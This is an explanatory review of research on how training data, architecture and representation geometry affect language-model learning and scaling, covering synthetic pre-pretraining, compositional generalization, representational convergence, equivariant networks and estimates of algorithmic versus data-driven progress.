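A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule. Here the grid was 12 by 12, each cell had one of ten states, and a small network with random weights determined a cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The researchers ran each automaton for many steps, turned each 2-by-2 block of cells into a token, and trained the model to predict the next token. They measured the complexity of the sequences with a file-compression program and discarded those that were too simple.

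Each sequence followed a new rule, so memorizing old sequences helped little. To predict the next grid, the model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids and apply it. This ability also helps a model predict text, but the model can often rely on common phrases and associations instead. Those shortcuts don't work on the automata, which may be why a model can learn the skill from a small amount of this data. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the automata are more varied per token, because text repeats many of the same patterns and topics.

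After training on 164 million tokens of automata, the models went through ordinary pretraining. The researchers kept the internal layers but replaced the input and output tables, since the old tokens meant nothing in English. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of text, about 600 times as much as the synthetic data. Its final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 6% lower than without the automata, a reduction of about 0.06 in the loss. It also reached the ordinary model's final perplexity with 1.6 times fewer tokens, including the synthetic ones.

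A model trained first on 164 million tokens of automata reached a final perplexity about 5% lower than one trained first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Only this first stage differed, and both models then trained on billions of tokens of text, so the result doesn't mean that automata can replace text.

The gains in reasoning were less consistent. On GSM8K, a 1.6-billion-parameter model solved 37.9% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 36.6%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

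Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the model after the synthetic stage to find out which were responsible for the benefit. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most. Attention heads that find earlier occurrences of a pattern were also 22 times as common in models trained on automata as in models with random weights. This is good evidence that the synthetic stage builds mechanisms for using context. But the researchers did not measure distances, dimension or curvature, so they did not show that a better representation geometry caused the gain.

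### Does the advantage survive a better baseline?

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of text. The automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%, whereas Lee and colleagues had reported a gain of up to 8.6% for a model of this size. Stern and colleagues then changed one setting, the size of the random numbers that fill the token vectors before training. Making these numbers 50 times smaller improved the model without automata by 9.0%, and the model with automata was no longer better. They did not search again for the best quantity of automata under this setting, so the comparison may slightly understate how much automata can help.

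The starting size of the vectors is a geometric property, and changing it requires no extra data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that it could determine whether a network learned a map or a lookup table. Here, changing it helped the model more than 164 million synthetic tokens did, although it may have worked by making training more stable rather than by lastingly changing the geometry.

Stern and colleagues then tuned each method separately. Automata still helped when added to 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, as did sequences of nested brackets, but the advantage had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. So synthetic structure can make up for some missing data when there is very little text, but the saving doesn't appear to carry over to the quantities used for language models.

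When the synthetic stage had to share a fixed computing budget with ordinary training, it never gave a lower loss on text. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating them worked better than using part of the budget on automata. An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens also gained nothing from the synthetic stage. Stern and colleagues mostly measured how well the models predicted text, and note that a concurrent study at larger scales reports better scores on some tests without claiming a lower loss.

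The models may also lose the structure they gain in the first stage. Once training switched to ordinary text, their predictions of the automata got worse almost immediately. The same happened when the first stage used computer code, which shares many of its tokens with ordinary text, so a change of vocabulary doesn't fully explain the loss. When the researchers instead made automata 5% of the data throughout training, the model kept getting better at predicting them, but its predictions of text did not clearly improve.

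## Does more data produce the geometry that supports reasoning?

If imposing a geometry helps little once a model has plenty of text, ordinary training may already produce a useful one. Experiments on small networks support this, but only when the added data contains new combinations rather than more examples of the same ones. The evidence from large language models is weaker because their developers often increase data and parameters together, and common measures of geometry are easy to misread.

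### Learning to combine familiar parts

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether an ordinary network can learn to combine familiar parts without an architecture designed for it. They built tasks from a shared set of modules, each a table of weights. In one experiment, each task mixed up to three of 16 modules in various proportions to make a small network. The network being trained received an input and a description of the task, and had to predict the small network's output. The researchers then tested it on tasks left out of its training.

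The number of possible tasks grows much faster than the number of modules. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 4,960 from 32. A learner that memorized each combination would soon run out of capacity. But the learners succeeded on new combinations after training on enough different tasks, and the number needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Given enough tasks, larger networks also did better, although they had more capacity to memorize. The researchers proved that a network can approximate every task in the family with a number of neurons that grows linearly with the number of modules. The general solution is therefore much smaller than the memorized one when the family is large.

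Redhardt and colleagues trained a linear decoder to read the modules and their proportions from a hidden layer. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. In the networks that generalized well, the decoder scored between 0.90 and 0.99, no matter how the researchers described the task. In the hardest case, they described it with just a few examples of its inputs and outputs. A linear decoder applied directly to those examples scored −0.23, worse than guessing the average. It scored 0.90 on the network's third layer, so training had evidently produced an arrangement that was not in the input.

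Well-organized input did not guarantee that a network would generalize. When the researchers gave the learner the exact list of modules, that information was linearly decodable from the start, but networks that failed to generalize lost it in their deeper layers.

This is good evidence that training on more tasks produces a particular geometry, but weaker evidence that the geometry causes the generalization, because the researchers did not alter the representations to see whether accuracy changed. They also proved that if a network solves nearly all the tasks, some decoder must be able to recover the modules, so part of the link between geometry and generalization is guaranteed. The proof does not guarantee that this decoder is linear, so the linearity is an empirical finding.

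"More data" here means more distinct tasks. The networks received freshly generated inputs throughout training, so they never ran short of examples. The choice of tasks also mattered. Networks failed when a module never appeared in training, or when one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. Accuracy also fell when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common. Transformers needed fewer tasks than simpler networks.

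### Why variety can replace quantity

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of images separately from the variety of combinations in them. They found that variety drove generalization and that quantity alone did not. As the training images covered more combinations, the networks developed representations in which the vector for an object is the sum of vectors for its properties. For example,

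red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle.

This arrangement greatly reduces the number of combinations a network has to see. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations but only 19 independent vectors (ten for the colours and ten for the shapes, minus one because adding a vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves the combinations unchanged). So 19 combinations determine the other 81, provided they link all the colours and shapes together. This is why an isolated group of modules caused problems in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments.

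Uselis and colleagues prove that networks with this structure can generalize perfectly from a few combinations. Two widely used image models, CLIP and DINO, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests they have the structure only in part.

Probes can overstate how much of this structure a network has. *Beyond Decodability* reports that a linear probe can often read each property accurately from networks trained from scratch, even though these networks do not represent objects as sums of their properties and cannot handle new combinations of them. The additive structure appeared only when the training data was very varied.

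### The same number of examples, but more commands

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar effect of variety on SCAN, the dataset of commands such as "jump opposite right". The researchers trained small Transformers of four widths on 100,000 examples each. Depending on the run, these examples covered between 4% and 80% of the different commands available for training, so lower coverage meant more repetition. The table gives the accuracy on test commands for three of the four widths.

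| Commands covered | Width 8 | Width 12 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16.9% | 70.3% | 79.2% |
| 8% | 46.8% | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| 16% | 76.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| 32% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| 64% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

In the narrowest network, covering four times as many commands raised accuracy by 60 points without adding examples. At 4% coverage, widening the network from 8 to 12 entries added 53 points, but widening it from 12 to 64 added only 9. Apparently, a network needs to be wide enough to represent the concepts, and beyond that, more varied commands help more than extra width.

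Coverage also changed the geometry. At low coverage, the vectors for individual words clustered by role, with actions such as "jump" in one group and modifiers such as "twice" in another. At high coverage, the vectors spread more evenly.

Lu and colleagues then tried to predict errors from the overlap between concepts, again using the cosine but ignoring its sign. To calculate a command's interference, they added up each concept's overlaps with the others, took the largest total and divided it by the number of concepts. Suppose the overlap is 0.1 between "jump" and "left", 0.2 between "jump" and "twice", and 0.6 between "left" and "twice". "Twice" has the largest total, 0.8, so the interference is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

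Commands with more interference were more likely to fail, but the relation was weak. At 4% coverage, the correlation between interference and a correct answer ranged from −0.07 to −0.28, so interference accounted for at most 8% of the variation in correctness. The researchers also compared the interference of different commands only within the same network, not across networks. Their results show that variety changes both geometry and accuracy, but not that it improves accuracy by reducing interference.

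The same measure worked on open language models. The researchers asked questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those where the model gave both facts correctly when asked separately. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters failed more often on the combined question when the two simpler questions interfered more with each other. The correlation was −0.86 across groups of questions with similar interference, although averaging within groups hides much of the variation between individual questions.

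### Do large models converge on one geometry?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge, even if one network learned from text and another from photographs. Text and photographs both record the same world, so networks that model either of them well enough may arrive at a similar structure. The more data and tasks a representation has to fit, the fewer structures it can have. If this is right, training data largely determines the geometry.

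To test the hypothesis, researchers need a way to compare networks whose vectors have different lengths. They can measure the distances between the same inputs in each network and check whether the two sets agree. They can also check whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that such comparisons can favour large networks because greater width or depth can raise the similarity score by itself. Depth can do this when researchers report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, since two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects by estimating how similar the networks would appear if the inputs were matched at random. After this correction, most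 of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data still had the same inputs as neighbours, but the distances between inputs differed.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replies that this comparison mixed up two questions. The local measures tested which inputs are related, while the global ones also depended on exact distances. When the researchers tested only which inputs are related, vision and language models converged at both scales, and generally more so as capacity grew. The convergence weakened as the researchers required closer agreement on distances.

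Agreement between language models also depends on how far apart the compared texts are. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.53 between models' distances across all pairs of web texts, but only about 0.10 across the nearest 0.5% of texts. This is compatible with the findings of Gröger and colleagues, who asked whether agreement increases as networks grow, because models could share a broad layout at every size.

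Some convergence therefore remains after the critics' objections, but mostly in which things the models represent as related. That may not make the models equally good at learning. In the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, the number of examples a network needs depends on distances and effective dimension, so two networks could have the same neighbours for every item and still need different amounts of data. Convergence among the most capable models also doesn't show that data is the cause, since those models usually have more parameters too.

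### Separating data from parameters

Pythia, a family of open language models, helps separate geometry from data quantity because its developers trained every size on the same text. Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* examines seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each layer, Xu tested whether the distances between representations depended more on the directions the model uses to predict the next token than on random directions.

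They did in the middle layers of every model, but in the late layers the result depended on model size. Models with vectors of 1,024 entries or fewer gradually lost this organization as training continued, even though their training loss kept falling. Models with at least 2,048 entries kept it. More text therefore improved the small models' predictions while making this aspect of their geometry worse. Xu attributes the lost organization to a few dominant directions that drift away from the ones used for prediction. Removing these dominant directions reveals that the useful organization is still there.

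Xu later replaced the online preprint with a different paper, which gives a reason to be cautious about distances in general. Two models can be almost identical by distance and still differ in what they predict. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, a model may give both "cup" and "glass" high scores. A small change in the gap between those scores can reverse the prediction, while a large change in the scores of thousands of unlikely words hardly matters. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) altered the last-layer vectors of ten language models along the directions that affect the scores least. These alterations moved the scores less than random alterations of the same length, but changed the predictions several times as much on average.

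Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small models, with 4 million to 75 million parameters, on 8 billion to 128 billion tokens, and also varied settings such as the batch size (the number of text sequences per update). They measured the effective rank of the output table, which turns a model's last-layer vector into scores for the next token.

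The best models usually had a high effective rank, but many poor ones did too, especially those trained on little data with large batches. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 out of a maximum of 100. Larger batches raised effective rank without reliably improving performance, and low weight decay reduced it substantially with inconsistent effects on performance. When the researchers tested the models on new kinds of text, the original loss predicted performance better than the geometry did. The last-layer representations themselves varied little between training settings and did not explain the differences in performance either.

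Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that existing measures of geometry mostly reflect training choices. A change in training can therefore alter the measured geometry without improving the model, which weakens the simple version of the view that data improves models by changing their geometry. But their models were tiny and their tests mostly measured loss, so the relation between geometry and performance could differ for reasoning in larger models.

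*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more widely spread representations predict text better, across several model families and kinds of text. The spread may help, or the same training choices may produce both. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* shows that the second possibility is realistic, which suggests caution about correlations between models that differ in many ways.

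Parameter count also had a limited effect on geometry in other measurements. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Parameter count alone predicted this resemblance poorly, and the model family, the subject of the text and the layer mattered more. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), small networks learned algorithmic tasks, and their representations first collapsed to a few directions. The lowest effective rank they reached in this collapse depended on the task but stayed the same across a 210-fold range of network sizes. For modular arithmetic, it was about 2.0 at every size. On the hard tasks, the geometry always changed before the ability appeared.

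These results suggest that the geometry comes from the content of the data more than from the number of parameters. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) similarly argues that the geometry of language models comes from the statistics of language.

The amount of data has a less regular effect. Li and colleagues followed OLMo and Pythia models through pretraining and found that effective rank first fell sharply, then rose while the models were memorizing short phrases, and then fell again as their performance on other tasks improved. Effective rank can therefore rise or fall as the amount of data grows, depending on the stage of training. As with Shen and colleagues' language model, more text in one training run also meant more computation.

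### Does the path of a solution reflect its logic?

None of this shows that the resulting geometry supports multi-step reasoning, so several studies have examined how a model's internal vectors change over a chain of thought.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, wrote 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps and restated each on 20 topics, from weather to sports, in four languages. They represented each step by the average of its last-layer vectors. They compared the positions of these vectors, the changes from one step to the next, and the curvature of the path they form. The table shows the average similarity in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters.

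| What the texts share | Position | Change between steps | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical form | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Position mostly reflected the language of the text, while curvature mostly reflected its logic. When the researchers shuffled the order of the steps, the similarity in curvature between texts with the same logic fell to 0.02. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because shuffling two texts differently leaves their steps mismatched, which would lower the similarity whatever curvature represented.

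The pattern barely changed with model size. The similarity in curvature was 0.46 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 0.53 for one with 4 billion and 0.58 for a Llama model with 8 billion. It was 0.52 for a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, although Alibaba trained that generation on much less text than Qwen3. So this aspect of geometry does not explain why larger models, or models trained on more data, reason better. Zhou and colleagues note that they cannot relate their measures to the accuracy of answers, because the models only read arguments and solved no problems.

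### An apparent change between 8 and 70 billion parameters

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) found a much larger effect of model size, but only in some subjects. Anderson compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on law, science, programming and mathematics, counting the directions needed to capture 95% of the variance. For law, the number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. It fell by about 20% for programming, hardly changed for science and stayed at 501 for mathematics. Anderson calls the change in law a "crystallization" of legal reasoning.

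The comparison has several problems. The smaller model was Llama 3 and the larger one Llama 3.1, so they differed in more than size. Anderson measured the dimension at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the figures describe how the models represented the questions. The samples were unequal, with 7,473 mathematics problems and 164 programming problems. Because 164 points can vary in at most 163 directions, the dimensions for different subjects are not comparable. The figure of 501 appears for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both, which suggests the calculation may have had a ceiling. If so, the dimension for mathematics could have differed between the models without being detected.

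The study also did not test whether the change in geometry made the larger model better at law. The difference it found between the two models could come from size, training or the method of measurement.

### How length and difficulty create false correlations

Response length is a problem for any study of reasoning trajectories. A common measure is directness, the distance between the start and end of a path divided by the length of the path. A straight path has a directness of 1. If a path takes T random steps of equal length in a high-dimensional space, it ends about √T steps from its starting point, so

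directness ≈ √T/T = 1/√T.

A path of 100 steps has a directness of about 0.10, and one of 400 steps has about 0.05. The same process produced both paths, even though the longer one looks less organized.

A researcher who ignores difficulty could then conclude that direct paths lead to correct answers. Suppose a model takes 100 steps on each of 100 easy problems and solves 90, and takes 400 steps on each of 100 hard problems and solves 30. Within each group, directness is unrelated to success. But the average directness is 0.088 for correct answers and 0.056 for wrong ones, because most of the correct answers are to easy problems.

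Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 32 models. To correct for response length, they used it to predict directness in each model they studied in detail, then checked whether the remaining variation was related to difficulty.

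The study compared six models trained for reasoning with ordinary models of the same size and family, so parameter count could not explain the differences. The table gives the median correlation between difficulty and directness after the correction.

| Subject | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | 0.26 | 0.24 |

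After correction for path length, reasoning models took more direct paths on harder programming problems. Before the correction, the figure was −0.73, and harder problems seemed to produce more wandering paths. Ordinary models showed no relation between difficulty and directness in programming, which suggests that training for reasoning changed how the models worked through hard problems as well as how long they spent on them. The difference between reasoning and ordinary models was small in mathematics and almost absent in satisfiability, so it is not a general signature of reasoning.

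The size of the effect also depended on the form of the correction, although the gap in programming remained under all four forms the researchers tried. It also remained when they looked at correct and incorrect solutions separately. This rules out a simple confusion of difficulty with success, but it also means the pattern is present when the reasoning fails.

When the representations followed a more direct path on hard programming problems, the written solutions often changed strategy and expressed uncertainty. Either the reasoning or the wording could have changed the path. The researchers tried to find a cause by altering the representations along a direction that encodes difficulty, but larger alterations did not produce correspondingly larger changes in the geometry.

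## Has progress come from better data or better models?

Language models have improved greatly since 2019, and developers have changed both the models and the data in that time. Geometry might explain much of the improvement if most of it came from better architectures and training methods, which shape a network's representations. The case for geometry would be weaker if most of the improvement came from better data, although data shapes representations too. The answer also depends on scale, because some changes to a model help a large training run much more than a small one.

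### Constant savings and changed exponents

In the usual scaling law, limited data adds B/D^β to the loss, where D is the amount of data. A better architecture could lower the constant B or raise the exponent β. Lowering B cuts the data needed to reach a given loss by the same factor at every scale, while raising β cuts it by a factor that grows with the dataset.

Suppose that an ordinary network has a β of 0.3. One new architecture halves B, which saves a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. Another has the same loss as the ordinary network after 1,000 examples, but its β is 0.4. To match what this second architecture achieves with D examples, the ordinary network needs

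1,000 × (D/1,000)^(0.4/0.3).

| Examples the new architecture uses | Examples the ordinary network needs to match half the B | Examples the ordinary network needs to match the higher β |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |

A researcher who compared the two architectures on 10,000 examples would measure a tenfold saving from the lower constant and only a twofold one from the higher exponent. At a billion examples, the higher exponent saves ten times as much as the lower constant. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) calls innovations "scale-dependent" if their benefit grows with the size of the training run, even if they do harm in small runs.

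### Networks with built-in symmetry

The best evidence that an architecture can change the exponent comes from physics and chemistry, where researchers often know the exact symmetries of a problem. If a molecule rotates, for example, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network f is equivariant if it always respects this rule, so that

f(g·x) = g·f(x),

where x is the molecule and g is any rotation. An ordinary network has to learn the rule from molecules in many orientations.

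Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2021) introduced NequIP, an influential early example, in *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*. NequIP predicts the forces between atoms, a task for which training data is scarce because each example requires a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. It represents each atom with ordinary numbers and with arrows and more complex geometric objects that turn when the molecule turns, so the architecture fixes part of the representation geometry before training. NequIP outperformed existing models with up to 1,000 times less data, and in some cases learned accurately from as few as 100 calculations.

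NequIP's proportional saving in data grew as the training set did. *Complexity of Many-Body Interactions in Transition Metals via Machine-Learned Force Fields* (2023) reports that in earlier tests, NequIP's error fell faster with added data than that of a version limited to ordinary numbers (scalars). Most of that difference came from adding arrows (vectors), and more complex objects contributed less. On transition metals, however, the rate at which error fell with added data kept rising as the objects became more complex.

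In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) tested this at a larger scale, with 34 million molecules and four architectures. The table shows the exponents they measured and how much more data or computation each architecture would need to halve its loss.

| What the architecture builds in | Data exponent | Data to halve the loss | Computation exponent | Computation to halve the loss |
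|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 9.4 times | 0.142 | 132 times |
| Arrows | 0.39 | 5.9 times | 0.173 | 55 times |
| Distances and angles among four atoms | 0.50 | 4.0 times | 0.255 | 15 times |
| More complex geometric objects | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

These architectures differ in more than their symmetry, so the table alone doesn't show that symmetry caused the differences in their exponents. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also varied the complexity of the geometric objects within the last architecture, and more complex objects again gave a better exponent for computation.

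The change is much larger than Sharma and Kaplan's theory predicts. In that theory, the exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension of the data. A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three. Removing those three should raise the exponent by about 5%, but it more than doubled. Symmetry seems to make the problem easier in some other way, which Ngo and Ravanbakhsh leave to future theoretical work.

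Training a network to respect the symmetry worked less well than building the symmetry into the network. When the researchers added a loss that penalized the unconstrained network for violating the symmetry, its scaling exponent for data rose slightly, its exponent for model size fell, and its exponent for computation stayed the same. Training also took six times as much computation. In another test, they trained the unconstrained network for 100 passes over 1% of the molecules, rotating them at random. The rotations prevented overfitting and worked about as well as fresh data, but the equivariant network's lead still grew with more computation.

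### Does the advantage always grow?

An earlier experiment gave a less favourable result. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary Transformer with an equivariant one at predicting how solid objects move and collide. The equivariant network had about half the loss at every computing budget, but its lead did not grow as the budget increased. The scaling exponents for computation were 0.236 for the equivariant network and 0.268 for the ordinary one, a difference within the margin of error.

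Halving the loss is still a large gain, because the ordinary Transformer, with an exponent of 0.268, would need about 13 times as much computation to achieve it. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers counted theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time.

Although the exponent for computation did not change, the exponents for training data and model size changed in opposite directions. With a practically unlimited supply of new examples, the data exponent was 0.73 for the equivariant network and 0.38 for the ordinary one, while the model-size exponent was 0.35 and 0.91, respectively. The equivariant network therefore gained more from additional data and less from additional parameters. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that the data exponent rose with symmetry, but in their study the model-size exponent rose too,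 which is why the exponent for computation increased. The studies used different tasks and architectures, and either could explain why their results for model size differ.

When Brehmer and colleagues limited the number of different examples, the equivariant network's lead over the ordinary Transformer widened. But the Transformer caught up when it trained for thousands of passes on randomly moved and rotated copies of the examples. So with plenty of computation, altered copies can sometimes replace a built-in geometry. HRM, the small network that solved grid puzzles, also relied on altered copies.

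This is the strongest evidence for geometry over data, because the architecture constrains the representations directly and the researchers measured how much data it saved. But predicting forces and collisions is not multi-step reasoning, and language has no known symmetry as exact as rotation. Yildirim's grokking experiments also suggest that a geometric constraint helps only when it matches the structure of the task.

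### From LSTMs to Transformers

For language, the most important change in architecture was the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, introduced in 2017. An LSTM processes text in order and stores information about earlier text in a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can access earlier tokens directly.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text. Loss fell faster with added computation for a modern Transformer (an exponent of 0.093) than for the LSTM (0.067). The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Because the researchers kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, computation grew roughly with the square of the data, so 29 times less computation corresponds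 to about 5 times less data.

This contradicts Sharma and Kaplan's observation that the two architectures have similar exponents on the same text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how to scale LSTMs and that better settings could narrow the gap.

Later improvements to the Transformer mattered much less. Reversing four of them, including how the model encodes the order of tokens, lowered the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Most individual changes saved less than a factor of 2, and their gains overlapped. If the gains had multiplied, all the changes tested, including the move from the LSTM, would together have saved a factor of 21.7, but the measured saving was a factor of 7.9.

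*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes similar results. Three improvements that help at any scale reduced the compute needed for a small version of GPT-2 by a factor of about 3.5, while the literature suggests that the Transformer reduced it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023. They estimate that all the changes since the LSTM had together saved a factor of 3,360, made up of

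- 352 from the move to the Transformer
- 3.7 from a better balance between model size and data
- 2.6 from everything else they counted.

Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and by that measure the first two account for 88% of the gain.

The estimate is very uncertain because it assumes that the measured trends continue over tens of thousands of times more computation. If the gap between the exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, even with performance at the scale of the experiments held fixed. The move to the Transformer and the better balance remained the largest contributions throughout this range.

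The factor of 3.7 also shows how hard it is to separate the contributions of models and data. It comes from following Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation to train smaller models on more text for the same budget. Gundlach and colleagues classify this as an algorithmic improvement, although it consists of training on more data.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on the baseline. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only some of the parameters process each token. If developers keep this design and just train larger models each year, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but they remain twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Measuring against the LSTM would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even though the design had not changed.

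Nobody measured the representations in these experiments, so the Transformer's advantage may come from a better geometry or from its ability to look up earlier text. Experiments on inference suggest that the two are partly separate, since researchers could disable the mechanisms that read the context without affecting what a network inferred from its geometry.

### Seven years of models and datasets

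Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, but they estimate from other studies that most older web datasets differ in efficiency by no more than a factor of 3. They add that newer datasets might matter more, citing an experiment that Patel and Han published in September 2026.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a publicly documented model recipe (including the architecture, optimizer and other training settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which developers selected from a much larger crawl of the web. Patel and Han then trained models from scratch with combinations of recipe and text, so they could change the recipe without changing the data, and vice versa.

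Patel and Han used computing budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. The largest was about one 60,000th of the budget used to train Chinchilla. At each budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and number of training tokens. The models learned from different text, so their losses were not directly comparable. Patel and Han compared their scores on OLMES instead, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

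A compute multiplier measures each improvement by how many times more computation the older version needs to reach the same score. At the largest budget, the multiplier was 12.0 for the change in data and 3.7 for the change in recipe. By this measure, better data contributed over three times as much as better models.

Patel and Han also tested whether the improvements depended on each other. They trained all 49 combinations at a budget of 3.16 × 10^18 operations and fitted the formula

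score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data.

The separate effects of recipe and data explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The remaining 12% includes random noise and cases where a recipe works especially well or badly with particular data. Patel and Han conclude that improvements to recipes and improvements to data are mostly independent.

Their other figures suggest more overlap than that. If the gains, measured in compute, were fully independent, changing both the recipe and the data should give a multiplier of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han report a combined improvement of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years. A formula can fit most of the grid well and still overestimate the gain from combining the newest recipe with the newest data. They also trained only one model for each of the 49 combinations, so noise may account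 for part of the difference.

### What kind of data made the difference?

The experiment is strong evidence that data quality matters, but not that quantity does. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the oldest collection, contains about 9 billion tokens, more than such a model would use, so the newer collections helped mainly because of their content rather than their size.

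The Pile, one of the collections, is larger and more varied than OpenWebText, with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions among its 22 sources, but models trained on it scored much worse. Patel and Han suggest that such material helps little on tests written in ordinary English, and they expect the Pile to do better in larger training runs.

It is also unclear how general the gains are. Developers now train classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model's performance. If that text resembles the material in the tests, a higher score may partly reflect the resemblance. Patel and Han expect that tests of programming or problem-solving would give very different numbers.

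Experiments on small models may overstate the value of careful data selection. Poor text takes up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model may be able to learn from nearly everything. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text more times.

Model improvements, however, may matter more at larger scales. Many of them prevent training from failing as models grow, or make it possible to use more computation, and an experiment with small models that already train reliably doesn't measure these benefits. Patel and Han also split text into tokens the same way throughout and tuned few settings other than the learning rate, so they believe the multipliers for the recipes are less certain than the error bars show.

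The headline figures overstate the conflict between Patel and Han's experiment and the work of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the most important change of architecture. They also chose the best balance of model size and data for every recipe, which removes the second-largest gain. Both studies found that the remaining improvements to models reduce computation by only a small factor in small training runs.

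Neither study separates the effect of data from the effect of geometry. Patel and Han did not measure representations, which either a new recipe or a new collection of text could have changed. Since more varied training commands changed the geometry of small Transformers in earlier experiments, some of the 12-fold gain from data may have come through changes in geometry.

### What counts as algorithmic progress?

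Estimates based on published models suggest much faster progress than these experiments do, partly because they use a different definition of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the increase in ability that greater training computation cannot explain. Better data therefore counts as algorithmic progress, as does anything else that improves a model without adding computation.

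The research group Epoch AI uses the term "software progress" for this reason. An essay in its newsletter counts better data as part of software progress and argues that better data may account for most of the improvement. The table compares estimates of the annual reduction in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

| Source | Annual improvement | Includes better data? |
|---|---|---|
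| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | No |
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 1.24 times | No |
| Patel and Han, data only | 1.51 times | Yes |
| Patel and Han, both | 1.57 times | Yes |
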